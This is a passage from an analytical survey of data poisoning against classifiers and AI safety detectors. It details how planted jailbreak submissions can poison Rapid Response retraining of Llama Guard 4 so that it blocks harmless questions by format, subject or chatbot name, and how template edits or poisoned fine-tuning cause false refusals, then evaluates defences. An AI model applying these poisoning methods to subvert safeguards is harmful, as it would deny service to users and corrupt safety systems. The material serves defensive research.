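He and colleagues tried a poisoning rate of 1%, with sentence structure as the trigger and a filter that used only words. On a dataset of 100,000 question pairs, the filter missed 0.4% of the poisoned examples, and the attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 4.4%. On SST-2, it missed 17.1%, and the success rate fell from 75.6% to 38.2%. But the first dataset still had about 1,000 poisoned examples and SST-2 about 670, many times more than the 50 that Wallace and colleagues used.

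The concealed poisons would probably get past the filter at any cutoff, since they add nothing to the count for the name they target. He and colleagues didn't test concealed poisons. A politician's name would show up in the questions that Yan and colleagues planted, but their poisons have written answers instead of labels, so a developer would have to sort the answers by tone before counting.

### How many poisons a larger model needs

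The attacks with user-supplied triggers needed similar numbers of poisoned examples but very different shares of the training set. Wallace and colleagues used 50, or 0.07%. Yan and colleagues needed 52, or 0.1%, for their 40% result. Wan and colleagues used 100, or about 2%. If the share determined success, an attacker would need more poisoned examples as training sets grow.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 documents were enough for training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or word pieces. The share needed for the largest set was therefore about a fortieth of the share needed for the smallest. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage at which developers usually build a detector.

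Logistic regression suggests a reason, since texts that don't contain a name contribute nothing to the gradient for that name's weight. If only the attacker uses a trigger, then no clean text contributes to the gradient for the trigger's weight.

A larger dataset will usually contain more ordinary questions about a well-known company. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of such examples by keeping the number of Biden poisons at about 260 and adding fair answers to other questions about him. The share of the model's answers that were negative fell from 44.5% with no fair answers added to 21.5% with 260 and 13.0% with 520. An attacker who targets a famous name would therefore probably need more poisons as the training set grows, while the number needed for an obscure company might stay nearly constant.

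The number of passes through the training data also matters. When Wan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on data containing the same 100 poisoned examples, the attack was more than four times as successful after ten passes as after two.

Evidence on whether larger models are easier to backdoor is mixed. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the attack that made James Bond look favourable worked more than twice as often on the model with 3 billion parameters as on the one with 770 million. But when they tried to make models fail at any task, the trigger lowered scores by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 points for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

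Yan and colleagues also found that the effect of model size varied between attacks. Among poisoned models trained with LoRA, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. But a model with 13 billion parameters was harder to poison than one with 7 billion in an attack that made models insert a pointless line of code into their Python programs. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models were more susceptible on average, with Gemma-2 as a likely exception. Sun and colleagues' two Gemma-2 models didn't show that trend either.

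Yan and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at ignoring noise, and a line of code unrelated to the request looks like noise. A consistent slant towards one name is a real pattern in the data, which a more capable model may learn faster. If that explanation is right, a planted link between an airline and the label "harmful" should behave more like the slanted answers about Biden than like the unrelated code, and a larger detector would not protect against it.

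## Planted false alarms in a jailbreak detector

In 2026, Huang and colleagues made a jailbreak detector block harmless questions because of their format, their subject or a chatbot name they contained. A process called Rapid Response trained the detector on jailbreaks submitted by outsiders, 18 of which came from the attacker.

### How Rapid Response retrains a detector

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed the process because fixed defences against jailbreaks kept failing, and attackers had publicly broken even leading ones within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues accept that some new jailbreaks will get through, and try to block each new kind after seeing only a few examples.

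The process starts when a person or another model detects that a jailbreak has made the chatbot give a harmful answer. A language model then writes many variants of the jailbreak in the same style, each with a different harmful request. If the original hid a request in a simple cipher, the variants hide other requests in the same cipher. The developer labels all the variants "unsafe", adds ordinary queries labeled "safe", and fine-tunes the detector on the mixture.

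Peng and colleagues tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three chatbots. They gave the process one example of each kind, and the language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each. After retraining, the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for modified versions, such as requests in Morse code when the training examples had used a different cipher.

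When the researchers only repeated the collected examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. An operator who dropped the synthetic data to keep out poison would lose most of that improvement.

Peng and colleagues checked for false alarms on WildChat, a public collection of real queries to ChatGPT. They set the detector's threshold to refuse about as many queries as before, and refusals then rose only slightly. But their "safe" training examples also came from WildChat, and they acknowledge that this result may come partly from tuning the detector to that source.

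The paper ends its review of earlier work with a warning that attackers who know about the process might design attacks to exploit it. Huang, who lists Anthropic as an affiliation, and colleagues studied that possibility. They report that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in the safeguards for some of its models, and that OpenAI has proposed similar methods for AI agents.

### Eighteen submissions among 900

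Huang and colleagues rebuilt the process with newer models. Their detector was Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, and Google's Gemini models wrote the variants. GPT and Claude models refused to write them. Half of the 6,000 training examples were WildChat queries labeled "safe", and half were variants labeled "unsafe". The variants came from 900 collected jailbreaks, 300 for each of three attack methods.

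The attacker's 18 submissions all used the same method. They made up 6% of the jailbreaks collected for that method and 2% of all jailbreaks collected. The language model wrote three or four variants of each submission, or about 60 in total, which made up 1% of the training set. The effective rate was somewhat lower because some submissions didn't always have the intended effect.

Outsiders' submissions could lead this process to add harmless texts labeled "unsafe" to the training set, even though an operator checks every submission. The attacker would then have the wrong labels that the subpopulation attack by Jagielski and colleagues requires, without choosing any labels. Huang and colleagues also show that poisoned submissions can make the detector miss real jailbreaks.

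In this study, the operator checked each submission with a language model that judged whether it was harmful and whether it still pursued the original harmful goal. The model judged 97% of the attacker's submissions harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary jailbreaks. About 88% of the attacker's submissions and 89% of the ordinary ones kept the original goal. This kind of check therefore gives an operator no reason to suspect the poisoned submissions.

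The rule for ending training wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't test the detector on harmless queries. Huang and colleagues trained the detector until it caught at least 90% of a separate set of jailbreaks for each attack method, and stopped before this figure began to fall.

### Blocking a format

To test formats without changing the content, the researchers took exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many subjects. They put the questions into plain text, a standard multiple-choice layout, and three formats that software uses to store or display data (JSON, HTML and YAML). They then poisoned the detector against one format at a time.

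The attacker's harmless texts also came from MMLU, so the detector might have learned to recognise MMLU questions rather than the format. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on GPQA, a separate set of difficult science questions. The results below are for a poisoning rate of 1%. Without poisoning, the detector flagged close to 0% of the questions in every format.

| Targeted format | MMLU, targeted format | MMLU, worst other format | GPQA, targeted format | GPQA, worst other format |
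|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 2.0% | 85.3% | 4.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 23.2% | 100% | 29.5% |
| JSON | 100% | 7.7% | 98.2% | 11.6% |
| HTML | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 1.8% |
| YAML | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 0.1% |

The false positive rates on GPQA are almost as high as on MMLU, so the detector learned to react to the format. Most of the attacks also affected only the format they targeted. The exception was the attack on multiple-choice questions, which made the detector flag more than a fifth of the MMLU questions in plain text and in YAML, but none in JSON.

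Plain text had the lowest rate, probably because most of the 3,000 safe WildChat queries are also plain text. A detector that blocked all plain text would have misclassified most of them in training, so this detector must have learned something narrower, perhaps the style of an exam question without markup. The result doesn't mean that 60 examples can make a detector block nine in ten ordinary messages.

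In a related test, Huang and colleagues targeted coding prompts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The poisoned detector flagged all of these prompts and none of the WildChat queries.

### Blocking a subject

The researchers also chose five MMLU subjects at random and poisoned a detector against each one, again at a rate of 1%. The false positive rate on the targeted subject was 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high school biology. The average was 77.8% on the targeted subjects and 4.7% on the others.

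Some subjects were harder to isolate. The attack on econometrics also caused many false alarms on other quantitative subjects, such as machine learning. The attacks on professional law affected a narrower range of subjects. In one set of experiments, the detector flagged 8% to 28% of questions about international law, but at most 10% of those about unrelated subjects.

The detector's average false positive rate of 4.7% on other subjects could still be enough to expose the attack. If 1% of harmless questions are about the targeted subject and the detector blocks all of them, along with 4.7% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is about 5.7%, and more than four fifths of the false alarms are on other subjects. An operator used to a rate near zero would notice. However, ordinary messages look less like exam questions, so the detector might block a smaller share of them than of the questions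 in this test.

For the same reason, the attack may do less damage to real users of the targeted subject. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether the landlord can keep the deposit doesn't phrase the question like a law exam. Huang and colleagues showed that the format attacks carry over to a second set of questions, but for the subject attacks they drew both the poisons and the test questions from MMLU.

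### Blocking a name

The experiments with names come closest to the airline example. Huang and colleagues targeted three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, one at a time.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how well this worked for ChatGPT. According to the main text, the poisoned detector flagged 98% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude. The caption of one chart gives 95% for ChatGPT and less than 12% for each of the other two names. Both sets of figures show that the detector blocked nearly all harmless questions about ChatGPT and allowed most of those about the other chatbots.

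These rates depend partly on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each weight update. Huang and colleagues report that the attacks were stronger but less precise with a batch size of 8 than with 16. With the smaller batches, a detector poisoned against Gemini flagged 98% of queries about Gemini, but also 56% of those about ChatGPT and 47% of those about Claude. The researchers don't say whether batch size explains the two figures for ChatGPT.

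Even with the smaller batches, the poisoned detectors flagged less than 1% of ordinary WildChat queries. Peng and colleagues used WildChat to check that retraining hadn't increased refusals, so all these detectors would probably have passed that check.

The source of the attacker's harmless texts affected how often the detector also flagged queries about rival chatbots. With synthetic queries unrelated to WildChat, it flagged nearly all queries about ChatGPT and 48% of those about Claude. With WildChat queries edited to include the word "ChatGPT", it flagged 19% of queries about Claude.

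Texts from another source differ from the safe examples in more than the name. Suppose every planted text asks about a chatbot's features, while few of the safe examples do. The detector can fit the labels by reacting to the name, to the subject of chatbots, or to both, and a question about Claude shares that subject. If the planted texts come from the same source as the safe ones, the same subjects and writing styles appear under both labels, so only the name helps to predict the label. Dixon and colleagues matched their test sentences in a similar way to measure how much a classifier relied on a word, whereas here the matching makes the detector rely on the word.

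Huang and colleagues also tried plainer submissions, such as real jailbreaks rewritten to mention the name, as the attacker does in the airline example. At the same 1% rate, the detector flagged only 9.5% of harmless queries about ChatGPT, 6% about Claude and 8.5% about Gemini. The arithmetic for logistic regression predicts that these submissions will cause fewer false alarms, because the other signs of harm in a real jailbreak slow the rise in the name's weight. An attacker limited to real jailbreaks could still inconvenience a company's customers, but most of the customers' questions would get through.

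A language model wrote the test queries for the names, because public collections contain too few real queries for some of them. Huang and colleagues expect the false alarms to spread less between chatbots in real use, since real queries vary more than synthetic ones. But all three targets are well-known AI products that people discuss in similar terms, so the experiments don't show how precisely an attacker could single out an airline, which has different rivals and customers.

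### Blocking ordinary questions in general

The researchers also tried to make the detector block harmless queries of every kind. They tested it on two sets of 1,000 WildChat queries, 779 queries from another collection of real conversations, and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

With 5% of the training set poisoned, the detector flagged between 39% and 50% of the queries, depending on the test set. A detector retrained without poison flagged between 0.8% and 3.2%. But the paper's introduction claims a rate of up to 88% on general queries with 1% poisoning, which would mean that a fifth as much poison raised the rate far more.

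The 88% figure may come from a higher poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues charted the same test at rates from 1% to 16.7% in an earlier workshop version of the paper. They made the same claim in that version's introduction, but they didn't specify in either version which experiment produced the figure. The range of 39% to 50% is safer to quote because the paper includes its poisoning rate and the clean detector's results for comparison.

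Even that result is surprising. At 5%, about 300 ordinary queries in the training set are labeled "unsafe", while 3,000 from the same kind of source are labeled "safe". A learner that went by the more common label would let nearly all such queries through. Huang and colleagues conclude that adding more safe examples may not protect a detector, and that an operator might need so many that the detector would adapt more slowly to new jailbreaks. They didn't test how many would be enough.

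This attack would also be hard to hide. An operator who measured refusals on WildChat after retraining, as Peng and colleagues did, would see them rise to at least 39% and could withdraw the new detector before it reached users. The attack on a single name passes that check, although it affects far fewer people.

### A resistant generator and a screen for submissions

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. For the first, they replaced the model that writes the variants with Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama hardened against manipulation. When they repeated the attack on professional law, the false positive rate on law questions fell from 98% to 0%.

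They tested this defence on only one target and didn't report how well the resulting detector caught jailbreaks. A weaker generator could make the detector worse at catching them. Peng and colleagues found that attack success was about 40% lower with their strongest generator than with their weakest, although the improvement wasn't steady. But the generator in their main experiments was an ordinary Llama model of the same size as SecAlign, and it worked well. Switching generators may therefore reduce detection only slightly.

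The second defence used a smaller Gemini model to inspect every submission before the generator read it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean ones. Its miss rate was higher for submissions aimed at coding prompts (24.1%) and multiple-choice questions (18.5%).

If the inspector misses 10.3%, about two of the attacker's 18 submissions get through, which would produce six or seven training examples instead of 60. The paper doesn't report what a detector learns from so few examples. To get 18 past the inspector, an attacker would have to send about 175, more than half the number of jailbreaks the researchers collected for the attacker's method. An operator would probably notice so many rejected submissions, especially if they came from a few accounts.

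The researchers also had the inspector try to remove the planted material so that the operator could still use the rest of the jailbreak. Of the poisoned submissions the inspector correctly flagged, 35% were left empty and 56% still contained traces of the planted material. Discarding flagged submissions is therefore safer than repairing them, and the operator would lose few genuine jailbreaks because the inspector flagged only 3.8% of clean submissions.

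Another defence, which Huang and colleagues mention but didn't test, is to check the synthetic variants for harm before training on them. However, some real jailbreaks are so well disguised that they look harmless, and the researchers' own judge failed to recognise 10% of ordinary jailbreaks. If it did no better on the variants, it would discard about 100 of the 1,000 real variants for one attack method to remove some 60 poisoned ones. Variants are easy to replace, but the discarded ones would tend to be the best disguised, and so the most useful for training the detector.

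### How much the defences settle

In the workshop version, Huang and colleagues called both tested defences "effective". The later conference version drops that word and puts more weight on what a stronger attacker might do. It argues that the results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the experiments used fixed, hand-written submissions. Other researchers have since got past several defences of this kind, including SecAlign, with attacks that adapt to the defence. Huang and colleagues believe automated attacks will eventually be able to manipulate any model that writes the variants.

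This is a good reason not to treat the 0% as final. But Huang and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack against SecAlign in the Rapid Response process, where the attacker's submission must also pass the operator's check and produce suitable training examples. The attacker also gets less feedback than when attacking a chatbot directly, because the effect appears only after the operator retrains the detector. The experiments support the claim that an operator who uses an unprotected generator is exposed, but not the broader belief about any model.

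The paper's impact statement makes the stronger claim that a system of this kind can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulated training data all at once. The experiments don't establish this. With SecAlign, the process resisted the one attack tested, and nothing in the paper shows that it became slower or generalised less well.

Several other conditions limit how far the results apply to real products. All the false-alarm experiments used Llama Guard 4 as the detector, and the paper tests a second detector only for missed jailbreaks. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4 on 6,000 examples, whereas a company may mix new jailbreaks with a much larger set of older data that contains more harmless uses of the targeted feature. They didn't attack a live system. Before publication, they notified the organisations they thought might be affected and received approval to publish, but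 they don't report whether any company's detector was vulnerable.

### False alarms without poisoned submissions

An attacker can cause false alarms without going through retraining. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied attackers who change the messages that reach a detector or poison a chatbot's fine-tuning. These attackers want to block as many of a user's requests as possible, whatever the subject.

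In the first kind of attack, the attacker alters a prompt template, the fixed text that an app adds to everything its user types, but leaves the detector unchanged. Adding about 30 characters of English words to the template caused Llama Guard 3 to flag 97.4% of harmless requests, which included general questions, mathematics and programming.

Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. When the added text appeared at a random place in the request, the attack succeeded 53.5% of the time against the first version, 79.6% against the second and 83.5% against the third. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had paid too little attention to deliberately caused false alarms. Short requests were also easier to block than long ones.

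The attack worked much less well on GPT-4o, succeeding at most 15.5% of the time. The researchers couldn't see GPT-4o's parameters, but this explains only part of the difference, because under the same restriction they reached about 85% on Llama Guard 3 with the added text at the beginning or end. They suggest that reasoning makes GPT-4o more resistant. This is doubtful, since OpenAI didn't train GPT-4o to reason at length before answering.

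For the second kind of attack, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's models on harmless requests paired with refusals. With 10 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests. With 20 examples and a trigger sentence in the request, it refused 77.8%. The second result depends on the trigger, although the paper's introduction describes it as a universal refusal. GPT-4o refused only 2.3% of requests without a trigger and 12.5% with one. These experiments trained the chatbot itself to refuse, so they don't measure how the same examples would affect a separate detector.

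These attackers need more access than the one in the study by Huang and colleagues. To alter a template, they must get into the user's software or persuade the user to install a bad template, and only people with that template lose service. To poison the fine-tuning, they must control the data or tools that the developer uses. Someone who submits jailbreaks to an operator needs no such access and can affect everyone who asks about the targeted subject.

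The two attacks also need different repairs. A user can stop the first by finding and deleting the added text, while an operator with a poisoned detector has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences that change how the detector handles each request but leave the added text in the template. Both reduced the attack's success, but with either one in place, the detectors caught less than 30% of harmful requests and raised false alarms on more than 10% of harmless ones, even when there was no attack.

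## Testing for a spurious association and removing it

As in the first airline example, an overall false positive rate can hide a group that the detector always flags. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless questions on every subject until a poisoned update makes it flag every question about one airline. If those questions make up 0.5% of harmless traffic, the overall rate rises from 1% to just under 1.5%.

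The damage is much easier to see in the false alarms. Before the update, one false alarm in 200 concerned the airline, and afterwards one in three did. But the operator has to find out which alarms are false, and someone has to notice how many of them concern the airline.

### How many questions a group test needs

The direct test is to collect harmless questions about the airline and measure the false positive rate on those alone. Five questions are enough if the detector blocks all of them, because the chance of that at the normal rate of 1% is one in ten billion.

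Detecting a smaller rise requires a larger sample. Suppose the operator tests 50 questions about each company and investigates any company with at least three alarms. A company whose rate has risen to 10% will reach three alarms 89% of the time, while a company still at 1% will reach three only 1.4% of the time. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% about as reliably, the operator would need roughly 1,700 questions.

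A chatbot that receives 100,000 harmless questions a day gets 500 about this airline, so it would collect 1,700 in under four days. A chatbot that receives 2,000 harmless questions a day would need almost six months. Someone also has to check that the questions are harmless, because real attacks can mention the airline too.

Testing many groups makes chance results more common. Among 1,000 unaffected companies, about 14 would reach three alarms by chance. If the operator requires five alarms instead, the expected number falls to about 0.15, but the test then catches a rise to 10% only 57% of the time.

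### Pairs that differ in one feature

A paired test needs fewer questions because it holds the rest of the text fixed. The operator takes harmless questions about the airline, swaps in another airline's name, and runs both versions through the detector. Only the pairs with different results matter. If the name has no effect, either version is equally likely to be the one flagged in each of those pairs, so the probability that the detector flags only the original version in all ten of ten such pairs is 1 in 1,024.

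The scores can reveal an association before it causes any false alarms. In the logistic regression example, the name adds 2.3 to the score of every question, even those that still get through, so a few pairs would expose the shift. In a neural network, the effect of a name can vary with the surrounding sentence, so the operator should use many different questions.

The operator can run such a test before an update reaches users, but the swap must not change the correct label. Swapping most airline names is safe, and so is changing the format, since an exam question is as harmless in JSON as in plain text. Replacing a word like "kill", however, can change the correct label.

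Both tests are limited because the operator must guess what to test. A list of 1,000 companies won't include every company, and some vulnerable groups have no obvious name. The single-feature test can suggest candidates from skewed words in the training set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs no list of features, but it shows only that the detector relies on a particular source.

### Reviewing alarms without knowing the group

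An operator can also start with the alarms and look for a pattern. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which alarms people should read first. The alarms come from monitors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. A monitor reads the record of an agent's actions and raises an alarm if they look unsafe.

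Across four combinations of dataset and monitor, 239 of 510 alarms (about 47%) were false, and the rate for each combination ranged from 39.4% to 57.9%. In a larger test with two of the same monitors, only 638 of 4,054 alarms (about 16%) were false.

These are shares of alarms, not false positive rates, so they depend on how common real attacks are. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless inputs and 90% of harmful ones. With 10,000 harmless inputs and 100 harmful ones, it raises 100 false alarms and 90 genuine ones, so 53% of its alarms are false. With 1,000 harmful inputs, only 10% are false. The study shows how much work it would take to review the alarms, but not how often the monitors interrupt harmless work.

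Raising the threshold would have removed true alarms along with these false ones. Yan and colleagues sorted the 510 alarms by the monitors' scores and took the least suspicious fifth. Of those 104 alarms, 50 were false, while a random selection of the same size would have contained about 49 false alarms.

The method starts with 40 records per setting that raised no alarm and that people have confirmed as safe. It then trains a second model to rank the alarms by how likely they are to be safe, without labels for the alarms. This is called positive-unlabeled learning, because the model has confirmed examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both.

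The confirmed examples are unrepresentative because the monitor accepted all of them, whereas a false alarm is a safe record that it rejected. The researchers therefore shift the safe examples' representations towards the boundary between records that raise alarms and records that don't. They also penalise the model less for giving a high rank to an alarm that looks safe. They train three such models, train a final model on their median ranking, and then adjust that model's ranking using similarities between tasks.

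Reviewers would find about 23 false alarms among the first 27 on the resulting list, compared with 12 if they followed the monitors' scores. In the larger test, the first 5% of the list contained 94 false alarms, compared with 34 using the scores. The original alarms stay in force until a person has checked them.

Yan and colleagues didn't test a poisoned monitor, and their method may work less well on one because it ranks alarms using the monitor's own representations. If poisoning has made harmless questions about the airline look like attacks in those representations, the method may rank them near the bottom. An operator who suspects poisoning should also read a random sample of alarms. In the example at the start of this section, about ten of 30 randomly chosen false alarms would be about the airline.

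### Retraining so that small groups count

Once the operator knows which feature is responsible, the simplest repair is to balance the data, as Dixon and colleagues did. In the airline example, the operator could add 54 harmless texts containing the name to the existing six, to match the 60 harmful ones. The operator could also replace the name in the planted attacks with the names of various other companies, which keeps the attacks available for training.

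Other repairs change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all *n* examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*. The six harmless texts that mention the airline contribute only six of 6,000 terms. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ, summed over the n_g examples in group g

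Sagawa and colleagues introduced the method for neural networks in 2019. Each group usually combines a label with a feature. For example, harmless texts that contain the airline's name form one group, and harmful texts that contain it form another.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the detector can use only the name. Ordinary training gives every text with the name a 91% probability of harm. The average loss is then 0.10 on the 60 harmful texts and 2.40 on the six harmless ones. Group DRO lowers the larger loss until the two are equal, at a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. The name's weight is then zero. A real network could instead memorise the six harmless texts, so Group DRO needs regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit individual examples.

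Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, does without them during training. If E is the set of training examples that its first model gets wrong, its second model minimises

Σ ℓᵢ over examples outside E + λ Σ ℓᵢ over examples in E

where λ is greater than 1. If the first model gets the six harmless airline texts wrong and λ is 10, they count as much as the 60 harmful ones. Developers still usually need some group labels to choose λ and decide how long to train the first model.

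Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a small, balanced set of examples. A neural network turns each input into a list of internal features, and its last layer assigns weights to those features. The developer fits new last-layer weights on the balanced set and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This can work if the network has learned features that identify harmful requests but gives too much weight to the name. It can't add features that the network never learned.

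### When the labels are poisoned too

In the airline example, the planted texts are real attacks with correct labels, so giving the harmless texts more weight helps. But if an attacker has flipped labels, the same methods can strengthen the attack.

Suppose the training set has 100 correctly labeled harmless questions about the airline, and an attacker adds ten more harmless ones labeled "harmful". A detector that uses only the airline's name learns a probability of harm of 10/110, or 9%, and lets the questions through. Group DRO treats the ten mislabeled examples as a separate group and raises the probability to 50%. Just Train Twice counts the same ten as errors by the first model and gives them more weight, so with λ at 10 the probability is also 50%. With a larger λ, the detector would flag the airline's questions, even though the attack failed under ordinary training.

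Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured this effect by running each method twice, once normally and once with all the poisons kept out of the set that the method amplifies. Besides Just Train Twice, they tested GEORGE, which groups examples by their representations and then applies Group DRO to the groups. They tested image classifiers on Waterbirds (birds on land or water) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities).

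| Method and data | Attack | Success, normal method | Success, poisons not amplified |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Targeted, correct labels | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | Backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 15.8% | 0.4% |

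The subpopulation attack succeeds when it lowers accuracy in the target group. That group was one of the largest in the dataset, and the classifier's overall accuracy was 66.0% instead of 90.8%, so a developer would have noticed. The experiment shows that Just Train Twice can amplify flipped labels, but it doesn't show that this would go unnoticed if the target group were rare.

The researchers also explain why loss alone can't distinguish flipped examples from genuine ones in small groups. Suppose the first model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% in the group it has learned best. If an attacker flips labels in that group, the model gives the flipped labels an average probability of 5%. The flipped examples then look harder to learn than every genuine group, as long as the model gives the correct label an average probability above 5% in each one. The theorem adds conditions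 on how much the probabilities vary within a group.

Last-layer retraining avoids this problem only if the balanced set is clean. If the developer draws the set from the poisoned data, the new layer will learn from the same wrong labels, much as the small face classifier did in Jagielski and colleagues' study.

### Voting between separately trained classifiers

A different approach limits how much any single training example can affect the predictions, so the operator doesn't have to find the poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts and trains one classifier on each, and the classifiers vote on each new input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding an example can't move any others.

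One planted text affects one part of the data and can therefore change at most one vote. Suppose 11 classifiers vote on a question about baggage, with eight for "harmless" and three for "harmful". If two votes change, "harmless" still wins by 6 to 5, but a third change would reverse the result. The number of added or removed training examples that can't change the answer is

ρ = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

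where the brackets mean rounding down. Here ρ is ⌊5/2⌋, or 2. With an even number of classifiers, the formula also has to account for ties. This number is called a certificate, and it holds however the attacker chooses the two examples. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it covers backdoors too, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

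On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, the figure was nine. Jagielski and colleagues' strongest attack on CIFAR-10 used 126 poisoned images, so a certificate against nine changes doesn't rule it out.

The figures also cover only the better-protected half of the test images, and a rare group is less likely to be in that half. If the developer splits the airline's six harmless texts between 11 parts, at least five classifiers are trained without any harmless text containing the name. They have to classify the question using what they learned from texts about other airlines, so some may get it wrong, and a vote of 6 to 5 has a certificate of zero.

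Voting doesn't remove a skew found throughout the data either. With 60 planted texts, each of the 11 classifiers gets five or six on average, and the ratio of harmful to harmless texts with the name is still about ten to one, so most of the classifiers could make the same mistake. If they voted 9 to 2 for "harmful", the certificate would be three, which guarantees only that adding or removing three examples wouldn't correct the false alarm.

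This weakness may not be specific to voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to get an input right, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisons. In the airline example, a learner would need to see about 1,000 of the 6,000 training texts to expect one harmless text with the name. If it needs that text, the limit is six poisons, give or take a constant factor. The paper argues that if the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

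The original calculation assumes that one wrong label is always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the certificates less pessimistic by calculating how many flipped labels it would take to change each classifier's vote. In the vote of 8 to 3, the attacker has to change three votes. If the three classifiers that are easiest to change need four, five and seven flips, the attacker needs 16 in total, so the certificate rises from 2 flipped labels to 15.

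With ten parts, this method could certify up to 26.5% more label flips for the median CIFAR-10 test image than the older method could with 1,000. Using fewer parts should also help rare groups, because each classifier is trained on more of the data. But the exact calculation applies to idealized, infinitely wide networks, and the guarantee covers only changed labels, so it wouldn't cover planted examples that the operator has labeled correctly.

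Operators may care more about a whole group of questions than a single one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a certificate for the smallest share of a set of test inputs on which the model would remain correct if an attacker had a fixed number of poisons to use against the whole set. An operator could calculate this for a set of questions about one airline, but would again have to choose the airline.

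### What a filter has to assume

Many defences try to remove poisoned examples before training. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this requires assumptions about the data or the attack, because a backdoor trigger can be just another feature.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. Each altered picture still showed a cat, and cats sometimes wear hats in photographs. A classifier trained on the altered collection became more likely to label pictures of other things as cats when the researchers added a hat. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball", just as a backdoor trigger would.

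Existing defences therefore rely on assumptions, and each fails when its assumption is wrong. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisons have unusual representations. Other methods assume that a trigger is small, or that training on poisons doesn't improve accuracy on clean data. Partition-and-vote methods assume that the features a model needs appear in many more examples than the attacker can plant. Khaddaj and colleagues think this last assumption is unrealistic because, as Feldman argued, many useful features are rare.

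Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when training includes one more of them:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains *k* other examples with it. To estimate this for CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data. They then removed the 10% of examples that appeared most closely tied to the strongest feature and trained a new model.

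In one test with 1.5% of the training images poisoned, the new method raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 85.1%. An older method, which assumes that poisoned images don't help a model on clean data, did slightly better in six of the eight tests. But when the poisoned images had correct labels and made up 10% of the data, accuracy on images with the trigger was only 71.3% with the older method, compared with 84.7% with the new one.

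The new assumption also failed once, when 5% of the data was poisoned. Random halves of the data already contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data at a time, but an operator who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned wouldn't know to do that.

For the same reason, a filter based on word counts can't separate the planted airline name from the name of the bank that criminals really impersonate. The operator needs outside evidence, such as a sample of real questions about each company.

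### Filters that remove clean data

A filter that always removes a fixed share of the data will discard genuine examples when there is no poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by letting the data determine how much to remove. Its filter works on image-text pairs, looking for phrases that recur in many examples and for images whose captions differ from those of similar images. It then ranks the examples in several ways and removes a set near the top of several rankings.

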